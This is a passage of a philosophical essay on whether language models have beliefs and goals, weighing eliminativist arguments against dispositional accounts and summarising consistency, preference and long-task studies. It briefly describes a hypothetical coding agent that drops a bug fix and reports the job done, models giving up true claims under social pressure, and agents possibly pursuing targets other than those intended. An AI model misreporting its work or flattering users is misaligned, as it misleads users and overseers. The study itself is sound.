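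Small changes of wording can also greatly affect a model's answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zhou and colleagues that accuracy can vary by up to 80% with the phrases a prompt uses to express certainty or doubt. These results come from old models, and according to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, larger models more often pass checks on the consistency of their answers, but the eliminativist's argument requires only that some inconsistency remain.

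Goals can come and go too. The coding agent might spend ten minutes tracing the faulty date check, then notice a warning about an outdated library. It might upgrade the library and report that the job is done, even though customers still can't book for 29 February.

Eliminativists can build an argument on such cases. Ordinary beliefs last. A woman who believes that a bridge is closed goes on believing it while she sleeps, and attributing the belief to her is useful because it tells us what she will do in situations where nobody has yet observed her. If a model asserts something under one wording and denies it under another, the wording seems to explain each answer, and a lasting belief seems to explain neither. Step by step:

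1. A belief or goal is a lasting state that shows itself in many different situations.
2. A model in such a state would behave accordingly whenever the situation called for it.
3. Models assert something in one situation and deny it in another that calls for the same answer, or they pursue an aim and then drop it.
4. So no lasting state explains what they do.
5. So they have no beliefs or goals.

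Even if the first four steps were right, the fifth would go too far, because the argument applies only to topics on which models answer inconsistently. Schwitzgebel found that models of the same generation gave very stable answers about the capital of France, and their confusion about manganese is little evidence about whether they believe the capital is Paris. The more basic mistake is in step 2, which doesn't take into account how dispositions work.

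### How dispositions work

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of event. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when something hits it. The blow is the stimulus, and the breaking is the manifestation. A glass can be fragile for forty years without ever breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object's dispositions do not seem to require any actual behaviour.

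If nobody has asked a model about something, its silence is no evidence that it lacks a belief about it. The eliminativist's cases are harder to answer, because the model was asked and didn't give the expected response. These cases would be decisive if the simplest account of dispositions were right. On that account, which Gilbert Ryle and W. V. Quine endorsed, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when it received the stimulus, so a glass that survives a blow was not disposed to break under it.

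Many philosophers have given up the simple account because of counterexamples. Suppose someone wraps a glass in thick packing and drops it, and it doesn't break. The glass is as fragile as before, but the packing has blocked the process by which a blow would break it. Philosophers call a condition like this a mask.

Some dispositions disappear when they are tested. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass, an exact duplicate of the others from its production line. If anything hits the glass, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it before it can finish breaking. The glass is fragile until it is hit. Lewis calls such dispositions finkish. A live wire with a fast circuit-breaker also has one, because the breaker cuts the current when somebody touches the wire, before it can kill them.

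A chatbot that has relied on a date for several exchanges may abandon it when the user asks "Are you sure?" The question becomes part of the text that the model processes, so it may have removed a belief that the chatbot held until then, as such questions sometimes do with people.

Behaviour can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a styrofoam dish, which is not fragile, and a man who hates the sound of styrofoam so much that he tears the dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish breaks after being struck, as a fragile dish would, but only because of the man. Similarly, a chatbot that agrees with everything its users say will agree with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France, whether or not it has that belief. Eliminativists can fairly argue that if a model can give a wrong answer despite having a belief, it can also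 give a right answer without one.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple account by saying that the packed glass is disposed to break when hit without the packing, but not simply when hit. An eliminativist could similarly say that a model is disposed to assert something under one wording and deny it under another, and that there is nothing more to know. Lewis's argument against this kind of move is that the sorcerer's glass and an unprotected one are physically alike, so if one is fragile, the other must be too.

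His reply applies well to the trained model, whose weights are the same whatever the user types. If those weights dispose the model to answer correctly when a distracting phrase is absent, it still has that disposition when the phrase is present. The reply does not work for what Smolin and Wilder call an instance, because an instance includes the text in its context window, so two instances with different wordings are not duplicates.

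Beliefs also show themselves in many more ways than fragility does. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this tends to say so, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. He calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype, and holds that no single disposition in it is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Failing to manifest one of them therefore doesn't remove the others. Claude called element 27 iron, but it also listed the three elements correctly, so it manifested some of the dispositions that go with knowing their order.

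David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that something is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. Their account suits language models well because testers can run many cases and count the responses. On this account, a model that names Paris in 990 of 1,000 rewordings of a question about France's capital has the disposition despite the ten failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that proportions are hard to make sense of when there are infinitely many possible cases and some count for more than others. Testers face a practical version of this problem because they choose the prompts. If half the prompts ask for a comic sketch in which Lyon is the capital, the proportion will fall for reasons unrelated to what the model believes.

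### When a mask is only an excuse

If there is no limit on when one may appeal to masks, one can use them to defend any attribution. Someone could claim that an anvil is extremely fragile but that something always masks its fragility, or that a chatbot believes that Lyon is the capital of France but something interferes every time it is about to say so. Philosophers have the same worry about definitions of fragility that include the phrase "other things being equal". If the phrase excludes every case in which an object survives being struck, the definition is trivial and applies to any object, fragile or not.

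In everyday life, people limit which explanations they accept for behaviour that doesn't fit a belief. Joe, the beer owner in Schwitzgebel's example, may keep quiet about his beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, and nobody would conclude that he doesn't know it is there. But if a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none, and he isn't under threat, trying to lie or misunderstanding the guest, people would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise he has any.

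Schwitzgebel considers whether a general rule could separate excused failures from the rest. One candidate is that a failure is excused when it occurs only in a narrow range of circumstances. He thinks this adds nothing, because it only restates what it means for a generalisation to hold other things being equal. He relies instead on practised judgement about how widely the pattern is likely to break down and how much the exceptions matter for the purpose at hand.

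That may be enough for Joe, because we have all spent our lives among people like him. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so it is reasonable to ask for more. A defender who blames a mask should be able to identify it by something other than the failure it is meant to explain. Removing the mask should restore the behaviour, but it should not produce the same behaviour in a system that lacks the disposition. If it does, the supposed removal may really be a hint. Packing meets all these conditions, because we can see it, and the glass breaks without it but a steel bar does not.

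*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* contains an experiment of roughly this kind. Suppose a user tells a model that she believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, then asks it to confirm that she believes this. The right answer is yes, even though her belief is false, but models often fail to give it. The researchers tested whether the models lacked the ability to answer correctly or were mistakenly answering whether the claim is true. When they suppressed the attention they had linked to the problem during answer generation, one model's accuracy partly recovered. Its accuracy did not rise on a control task that asked it to check the same claim, so the intervention had not simply improved its performance overall.

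This looks like a mask. The model had the ability to some degree, but a habit of checking facts, which is usually desirable, interfered with it. The recovery was only partial, occurred in one model, and concerned the ability to report what users believe. Still, it shows that researchers can test whether something is masking an ability.

### The robustness strategy

Eliminativists can respond by treating the matter as one of evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the Robustness Strategy with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other instructors set. The tutor begins to wonder whether she has been cheating, or has memorised the answers to questions that he reuses. Applied to a model M and a capability C, the reasoning runs:

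1. If M has C, then M should perform robustly on every type of task for which having C is enough.
2. M fails at some task of this type.
3. So we should lower our credence that M has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of M's success at any of these tasks.

How far credence should fall depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a tester asks ten yes-or-no questions that all depend on one fact. A model that believes the fact gets each question right with probability 0.9, because masks occasionally interfere, while a model with no belief guesses and is right half the time. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds in favour of belief by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and a right answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After nine right answers and one wrong one, the odds have grown by a factor of

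1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40.

The single failure lowered the tester's confidence, but the ten answers together raised it greatly. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that guessing is the only alternative to belief. If the model might also have memorised these wordings, the nine successes are weaker evidence of belief. This is why the tutor learns more from other people's tests than from his own.

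Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the strategy can be informative, but they give several reasons for caution. One draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is the underlying ability, such as knowledge of grammatical rules, and performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. Distraction or a heavy mental load can spoil a person's performance without affecting their competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) have applied the distinction to language models, where a task may make extra demands unrelated to the ability being tested.

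Models' difficulty in counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" illustrates this. A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of perception rather than thought. The division into tokens is a convincing mask because people can find out how a model divides words without looking at its mistakes, and can remove the obstacle by typing the letters with spaces between them. If a model still miscounted the separated letters, that would count against this explanation.

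Human errors provide another reason. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake" often confidently remember that it included "sleep". Many also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the Bible it was Noah. Smaller and earlier language models made the same mistake about Moses. Models also learned an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models still gave it when somebody changed the riddle so that the mother died.

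Such parallels show that a model can fail like this and still have the relevant knowledge, but they don't show that it does. Psychologists can tell that people who fall for the Moses question have the right belief by asking them who built the Ark, and the same check works for a model. If it names Noah when asked directly, the misleading question probably masked what it knew. If it names Moses, the failure should count as evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

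Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how much a test must differ from the training data. A familiar puzzle with the characters' names changed may still be too similar for success to prove much. It is also unclear how finely to define a capability. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a model without it fails the test however well it answers, but under a definition loose enough to ignore all such details, chess computers may count as having beliefs.

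The first step has a further weakness when C is a belief, because a belief alone is enough for hardly any task. Schwitzgebel cites an example from Roderick Chisholm, in which Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. This disposes him to go there only if he wants to pick her up and knows the way. Likewise, a model can use what it believes about Paris only if it understands the question and is trying to answer truthfully. If step 1 covers only tasks for which the belief alone is enough, models hardly ever face one, and step 2 is hard to establish. If it also covers tasks that require understanding and honesty, a model may fail because it lacks one of those, not the belief.

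### Partly believing

Some people seem neither to have a particular belief nor to lack it. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man, though she rarely thinks of them as exceptions. It is natural to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid.

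Schwitzgebel calls cases like this in-between believing. Ellen feels sure of the rule in some situations and would reject it in others. We could know all her dispositions and still have no simple answer to whether she believes it, so he does not think she has a definite belief that we are unable to discover. Nor does she have a middling degree of confidence, like someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning. He thinks it is best to describe the mixture and leave it there.

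If a model's dispositions are mixed in this way, its intermittent behaviour supports "partly believes" better than "does not believe". This would not support eliminativism, which holds that the attribution is false, because in an in-between case denying the belief is as misleading as asserting it. However, not every inconsistent system is an in-between believer. Ellen's answers follow a pattern, since they depend on whether a word like "anarquista" comes to mind. Schwitzgebel judged that the chatbots of early 2025 probably had no belief about waffles and eggs at all, even in his reduced sense of belief, which leaves out conscious experience.

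Representationalists explain these cases differently. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, borrow a distinction between failures of storage and failures of access from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism*. Twenty years after university, you may be unable to recall an old friend's name but pick it out at once from a list. Your brain must still store the name, so the failure is one of access. In another of their examples, Ben reads that the bridge on his route to work has closed and works out a detour, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Moore and Botterill suggest that tiredness kept him from using his new belief, or that an older belief still controlled his driving.

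In other cases, they think, a person holds two contradictory beliefs, and circumstances determine which one affects their behaviour. If the same is true of a language model that reliably asserts something under one wording and denies it under another, the model has two beliefs on the subject, and the eliminativist is wrong to infer from the contradiction that it has none.

In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) suggests that many supposed in-between beliefs are degrees of belief that depend on context. Someone's degree of belief in a proposition can be 0 given one set of background information and 1 given another. Language models are similar in that every probability they compute is conditional on the text so far. But these are probabilities of the next token, and a model writing a comic sketch may give "Lyon" a high probability without being at all confident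 that Lyon is the capital of France.

Rowbottom also gives a good example against simply counting dispositions. A man standing by a frozen pond tells himself that the ice is thin, shudders and skates warily, but he warns nobody and doesn't correct people who say that it is safe. He has only some of the dispositions in the stereotype, but he is sure that the ice is thin and stays quiet because he hopes to see someone fall through. Schwitzgebel can agree, because an intention to deceive is one of his excuses, but the example shows that testers need to know *why* a disposition failed to show itself before they can interpret the failure.

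### Four causes of intermittent behaviour

A model's behaviour may show beliefs and goals only intermittently for at least four reasons, and we would expect different results from each when somebody repeats or rewords a question. A "fresh" conversation here means one that begins with an empty context window.

| Cause | Same wording, fresh conversations | New wording, fresh conversations | New wording, same conversation |
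|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | One answer dominates, with scattered exceptions | The same answer dominates | Usually the same answer, though an early slip may persist |
| A mask | The failure recurs while the mask is present | Failures occur only where the mask is present | The right answer returns when the mask is gone |
| A state within one context | Different conversations may settle on different answers | Different conversations may settle on different answers | The answer stays the same and fits with related answers |
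| No state | Answers vary, or the exact wording fixes them | Answers change without a useful pattern | Answers change, and related answers conflict |

Random sampling can make a model contradict itself surprisingly often. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and one wrong answer the remaining 0.1, two runs of the same question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), although the model hasn't changed. An operator can switch this variation off. In longer replies, an unlucky token can also affect everything after it, because the model treats its own earlier words as part of the text to continue. This may be why Claude said "iron" before it had counted, though one reply isn't enough to tell. Sampling explains away contradictions only when the probabilities strongly favour one option. If a model is equally likely to choose waffles or eggs, the random choice isn't hiding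 a preference.

Masks tend to produce regular failures. If a model answers wrongly every time a prompt expresses great certainty, and correctly otherwise, chance would not explain the pattern. Repeating the same prompt will not reveal the pattern, so the tester has to vary one feature of the wording at a time.

A state that exists within only one context produces answers that agree within a conversation but differ between conversations. For example, a chatbot might choose waffles and defend them throughout one conversation, then do the same for eggs in the next. If the believer is an instance, this isn't an inconsistency, because the tester has asked two different believers. If the believer is the trained model, the disagreement counts against attributing either belief to it. Agreement within a conversation is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the model can read its earlier answer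 and repeat it. A better test uses consequences that the conversation hasn't mentioned, for example by asking the chatbot to plan a breakfast for one guest and seeing which dish it picks.

The eliminativist needs to show that the model has no state at all, and repeating a question cannot alone establish this or rule it out. With random sampling switched off, a model that has no view on a subject will still give the same answer to the same words every time. Stronger evidence would come from rewording the question and asking related ones, if the answers changed when nothing relevant had changed, no identifiable feature of the prompts explained the changes, and the model's answers to one question didn't help to predict its answers to the next. To support eliminativism in general, this would have to hold for every subject, including Paris.

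The same tests apply to the coding agent that abandoned the date bug to upgrade a library. An engineer can restart it from the moment it saw the warning. If it goes back to the bug in nine runs out of ten, the detour probably resulted from sampling. If it always abandons the bug when the warning is there and finishes the repair when the engineer deletes the warning, something about the warning was masking the goal. The software may also have cut the user's instruction from the context window to make room for newer text. In that case the agent had the goal and lost it, and repeating the instruction should restore it. But if the agent switches to whatever task is mentioned in the latest file, even with the instruction still in the context window and no warning to distract it, then fixing the bug was probably never its goal.

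## What consistency tests find in current models

If a model has no view on a subject, its answer to one question about it should do little to predict its answer to another. Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. They presented the same evidence about an uncertain matter in sixteen separate prompts, each asking a different question. They checked whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers.

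They took 500 cases from each of three areas:

- In the medical cases, the prompt gives a patient's age, body mass index, medical history and so on, and the uncertain matter is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf is a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The prompt gives everything one player has seen so far, and the uncertain matter is whether a particular other player is a werewolf.
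- In the social science cases, the prompt describes two versions of a survey experiment, and the uncertain matter is whether the first produced the higher average result.

Three of the sixteen questions ask how likely something is. The model answers with a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by picking one of five ranges. A fourth question asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also ask for a decision but specify when to act. Four state a probability threshold. Four offer a bet that, in the medical cases, gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The last four say that missing a real case is r times as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19. Since a bet is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), these values match thresholds of 33.3%, 20%,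 10% and 5%.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of having a disease. It should accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, because the bet gains 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.5 points on average. It should decline the same bet with a prize of four points, which loses 0.25 points on average. If it accepted the four-point bet and declined the nine-point bet, no degree of belief would justify both choices.

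### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z and let it range from 0 to 1. They assume that the sixteen answers are independent given z, so z has to account for everything that links them. For a yes-or-no answer aⱼ to prompt j, the formula is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals −αⱼ/βⱼ, and a larger βⱼ makes the switch sharper. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the formula treats the answer as a random draw whose average is z. These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour at all if the curves connecting it to the answers were flexible enough.

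They fitted the formula for each model and area on about 64% of the cases, used another 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They inferred z from a model's three likelihood answers to predict its thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions partly by concordance, which is how often the formula correctly ranks two cases that got different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

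For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models did much worse. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a model answered all sixteen prompts in the requested format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and less than 1% for the GPT-5.6 models. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

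A harder test was to predict kinds of decision that had played no part in the fitting. For this they used one formula for every framing:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)],

where τⱼ is the threshold that the prompt states or implies. With α = 0 and β = 3, for example, a model with z = 0.15 would screen the patient 80% of the time when the threshold is 10%, but only 26% of the time when it is 20%. Smolin and Wilder fitted this formula to two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted it to two areas and predicted the third, and they combined the two tests. Concordance for the most capable models stayed close to 1, with R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. An observer who knows how such a model acts on its estimates in Werewolf and in medicine can therefore predict how it will bet on a social science experiment, given some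 of its other answers about that experiment.

Weaker models lost much more accuracy in these tests. They also showed framing effects, and often required a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the answer to the one question that asked for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

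This is strong evidence against the claim that nothing lasting links a capable model's answers to differently worded questions. It doesn't establish that the link is a belief. Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They take no position on whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state or on which entity the inferred beliefs belong to. They studied only one-off decisions about matters with two possible answers.

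A sceptic can point to a hypothetical program that calculates the probability of kidney disease from a patient's details and applies it correctly in all sixteen prompts. That single number would predict the program's answers perfectly, yet few people would say that the program believes the patient is ill. The example is fair, but it doesn't rely on inconsistency, so a sceptic who uses it has to say what belief requires besides consistency.

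### How beliefs hold up beside other beliefs

A model might answer consistently about one matter and still drop its answer when something else comes up. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

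γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is the lowest support that any believed statement in the same area receives. Dies and colleagues did not ask the models for these probabilities. They trained probes to classify a model's activations as representing something true, false or neither, and to find Pr(P | x) they ran the probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

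The tests covered twelve open models released between February 2024 and March 2025, all much older than GPT-5.6. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. The support a statement had on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The stability values depend on how Pr(P | x) is estimated, and a second method put most of them near 1.

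Dies and colleagues tested whether stability affects behaviour by pairing statements that had similar support but different stability, then having a simulated user dispute each one three times. The model's probability for the less stable statement changed more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and area. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 in probability per challenge, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero. Stability may help to predict which beliefs a user can shift, but the evidence is still weak.

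### Beliefs under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, applied much more pressure. They picked five claims that people would be very reluctant to give up: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 had to defend these claims through a conversation of twenty turns. None of the turns offered evidence against the claims. Some appealed to friendship and trust, and others used general scepticism. For example, a sceptical challenge might get the model to agree that its convictions are only statistical products of its training, then argue that it can't be sure about the Moon landings.

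Every model tested withdrew its claims under at least one approach. The older models usually gave in within three to eight turns, and some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user said that friends should trust each other. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to trust but gave in to sceptical arguments. None of the models kept its claim while admitting that it had no answer to the argument.

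The design makes it hard to tell how fragile the claims were. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so in any run. A model that gives in during 20% of conversations would fail this test 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). They also treated suspending judgement the same as endorsing the falsehood, although a philosophy student who concedes in a seminar that she can't prove the Earth is round does not therefore believe it is flat. They excluded answers that a model explicitly marked as hypothetical, but acknowledge that some models may have been playing along without saying so. They did not test people with the same conversation.

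They conclude that these five claims did not have the protected status of core beliefs under the conditions they tested, and they say their argument does not depend on whether models have beliefs at all. The result still bears on ordinary belief, because one of Schwitzgebel's conditions was that a believer's dispositions stay fairly stable unless it meets new evidence, and these models changed their answers without any. How much this counts against their having beliefs depends on how often it happens, which the study does not report, and on how far the change goes. If a model that has just agreed that the Earth is flat still plans a flight from Santiago to Sydney across the South Pacific, it has probably changed only what it says about the topic.

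The study is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's because the two varied different things. Smolin and Wilder changed the question while keeping the evidence the same, and carried nothing over from one prompt to the next. Sokol and colleagues kept to one question as the conversation grew, so every concession stayed in the context window. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that earlier text in the context affects a model's answers even when no user is arguing. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the passages.

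### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise the absurdity. For each of 200 propositions, they told twelve models (eleven open ones and Claude Haiku 5.5) that someone had sincerely made a statement such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether it made sense.

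Overall, the models ranked these sentences below ordinary ones but above outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. The models' judgement changed when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own. This removes the absurdity because she is no longer asserting the first half. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences in the same setting.

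Zheng and colleagues then looked at how the models reach these judgements. In one task, a model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of twelve situations. In another, it was given a sentence she had said and rated how likely each situation was. In one situation, Robin has evidence that something is true but believes that it is false. Many models rated her as unlikely to say the paradoxical sentence in that situation, but still treated the situation as a possible explanation when she did say it. These mismatches were more common with reasoning switched on. From these results, and because some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

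The mismatch may arise because someone who is told that Robin said something very odd has to explain it, and may reasonably settle on a situation in which they would have expected her to say something else. In any case, the experiment tests whether models understand what assertion requires, and it uses only Robin's assertions. A small child can believe that there are biscuits in the tin without being able to say what is wrong with Moore's sentence. Learning about a model's own beliefs would require examining its own assertions, for example by checking whether it tells a user that a file exists and then acts as though it might not.

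### Whether preferences form a consistent ranking

Goals call for a different kind of consistency. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to favour the first. Since models sometimes give different answers to the same question, they treated the value of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

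P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for instance, the model picks x 76% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The larger models' preferences between gambles also came closer to what their preferences between outcomes implied. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with their highest measured value more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

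The consistency is impressive, but it does not show that the ranking directs what a model does. A model could have learned how people tend to rank outcomes and reproduce that ranking when asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings resemble each other more, and they suggest overlapping training data as the reason. That origin would not settle whether models have goals, since people also pick up many of their preferences from those around them. The important evidence about goals is how models choose when their choices have consequences.

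*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their answers to prompts that described a more detailed situation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that these situations were still hypothetical and has models choose between real tasks instead. It also cites a 2026 comparison of stated and revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

Measured preferences seem to affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *AI Revealed Preferences* also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve the models' work, with no reliable effect. These null results are hard to interpret because if a model already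 does every task as well as it can, offering it something it prefers will not improve its work, even if the preference is real.

Some inconsistencies that appear to be in a model's preferences are really in its beliefs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests six models' estimates of what a *user* would want when choosing flights, apartments or hotels. If the estimates are consistent, an offer's worth to the user should be v − p, where v is a fixed dollar value for the item and p is its price. A model that values one flight at $400 and another at $300 should then treat the user as indifferent when the first costs $100 more. The models' answers were persistently inconsistent, especially across question types. This test is stricter than Smolin and Wilder's main one, which gives each prompt its own αⱼ and βⱼ. A model that is more cautious about bets than about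 thresholds can still be highly predictable in their test, but it will fail one that puts every answer on the same dollar scale.

### Scattered failures on long tasks

When an agent fails at a long task, it may be consistently pursuing something else, or it may be making different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by splitting a model's error into parts:

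error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the error from differences between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its average behaviour is correct. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and real software bugs for coding agents to fix.

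Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, but this did not fully explain the rise. When Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each task into a shorter and a longer half, the longer runs were much more incoherent, though both halves scored about equally well. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time, which suggests that it had no settled preference on the matter.

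Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail inconsistently, in ways that do not reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. Their measure does not support the conclusion an eliminativist might draw from this, that the models have no goals. In the coding tasks, an agent either passes or fails each test of its repair. If it passes a certain test with probability p, its average error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The error-incoherence, which is the share of the error due to variance, is therefore p. An agent that passes in nine runs out of ten scores 0.9, and one that never passes scores 0. High incoherence here means that an agent is failing tests that it passes in other runs, as one would expect of an agent that has the goal of repairing the program and sometimes makes mistakes.

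The results do count against a hidden goal that consistently pulls an agent away from its task, because such a goal would show up as bias. They are also compatible with the orderly rankings found by Mazeika and colleagues, who combined many answers to estimate an average value for each outcome. Combining answers removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure.

### Whether success at long tasks requires wanting things

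The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that success at long tasks is itself evidence of something like desire. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in a complicated world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that picks a new target whenever it meets an obstacle will rarely end up where it set out to go.
3. So a system that reliably succeeds at such tasks keeps returning to the same target.
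4. To keep returning to a target despite obstacles is to want it, in a purely behavioural sense.
5. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants things in that sense.

Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. He also thinks the target may differ from the one the developers trained for.

Uncorrected mistakes matter more the longer a task is. If an agent goes wrong at 5% of steps and never recovers, its chance of completing fifty steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten of these mistakes, its chance rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. Hägele and colleagues similarly write that variance accumulates unless something corrects it. An agent that often succeeds at long tasks must be correcting its mistakes somehow, and a correction has to bring it back towards something.

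Hägele and colleagues' coding results fit this argument but do not confirm it. The longer runs did not score much worse than the shorter ones, as they should have if agents tended to lose their target as a run went on. However, the researchers did not record whether the agents in the longer runs had met obstacles and got round them, and the models they tested are no longer the most capable.

The argument also has two weak points. First, the length of a task is only a rough guide to the number of obstacles. A program that translates a thousand pages one sentence at a time can translate page 600 without keeping track of an earlier aim. Second, the correction may come from outside the model. If the surrounding software runs the tests after every edit and sends the agent back until they pass, the software is supplying much of the persistence. An engineer could test whether the agent fixing the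 date bug persists without that help by moving the faulty file, breaking the test program or withholding the test results. If the agent finds the file, repairs the test program or writes its own test, and then returns to the date check, it has the goal in Soares's sense.

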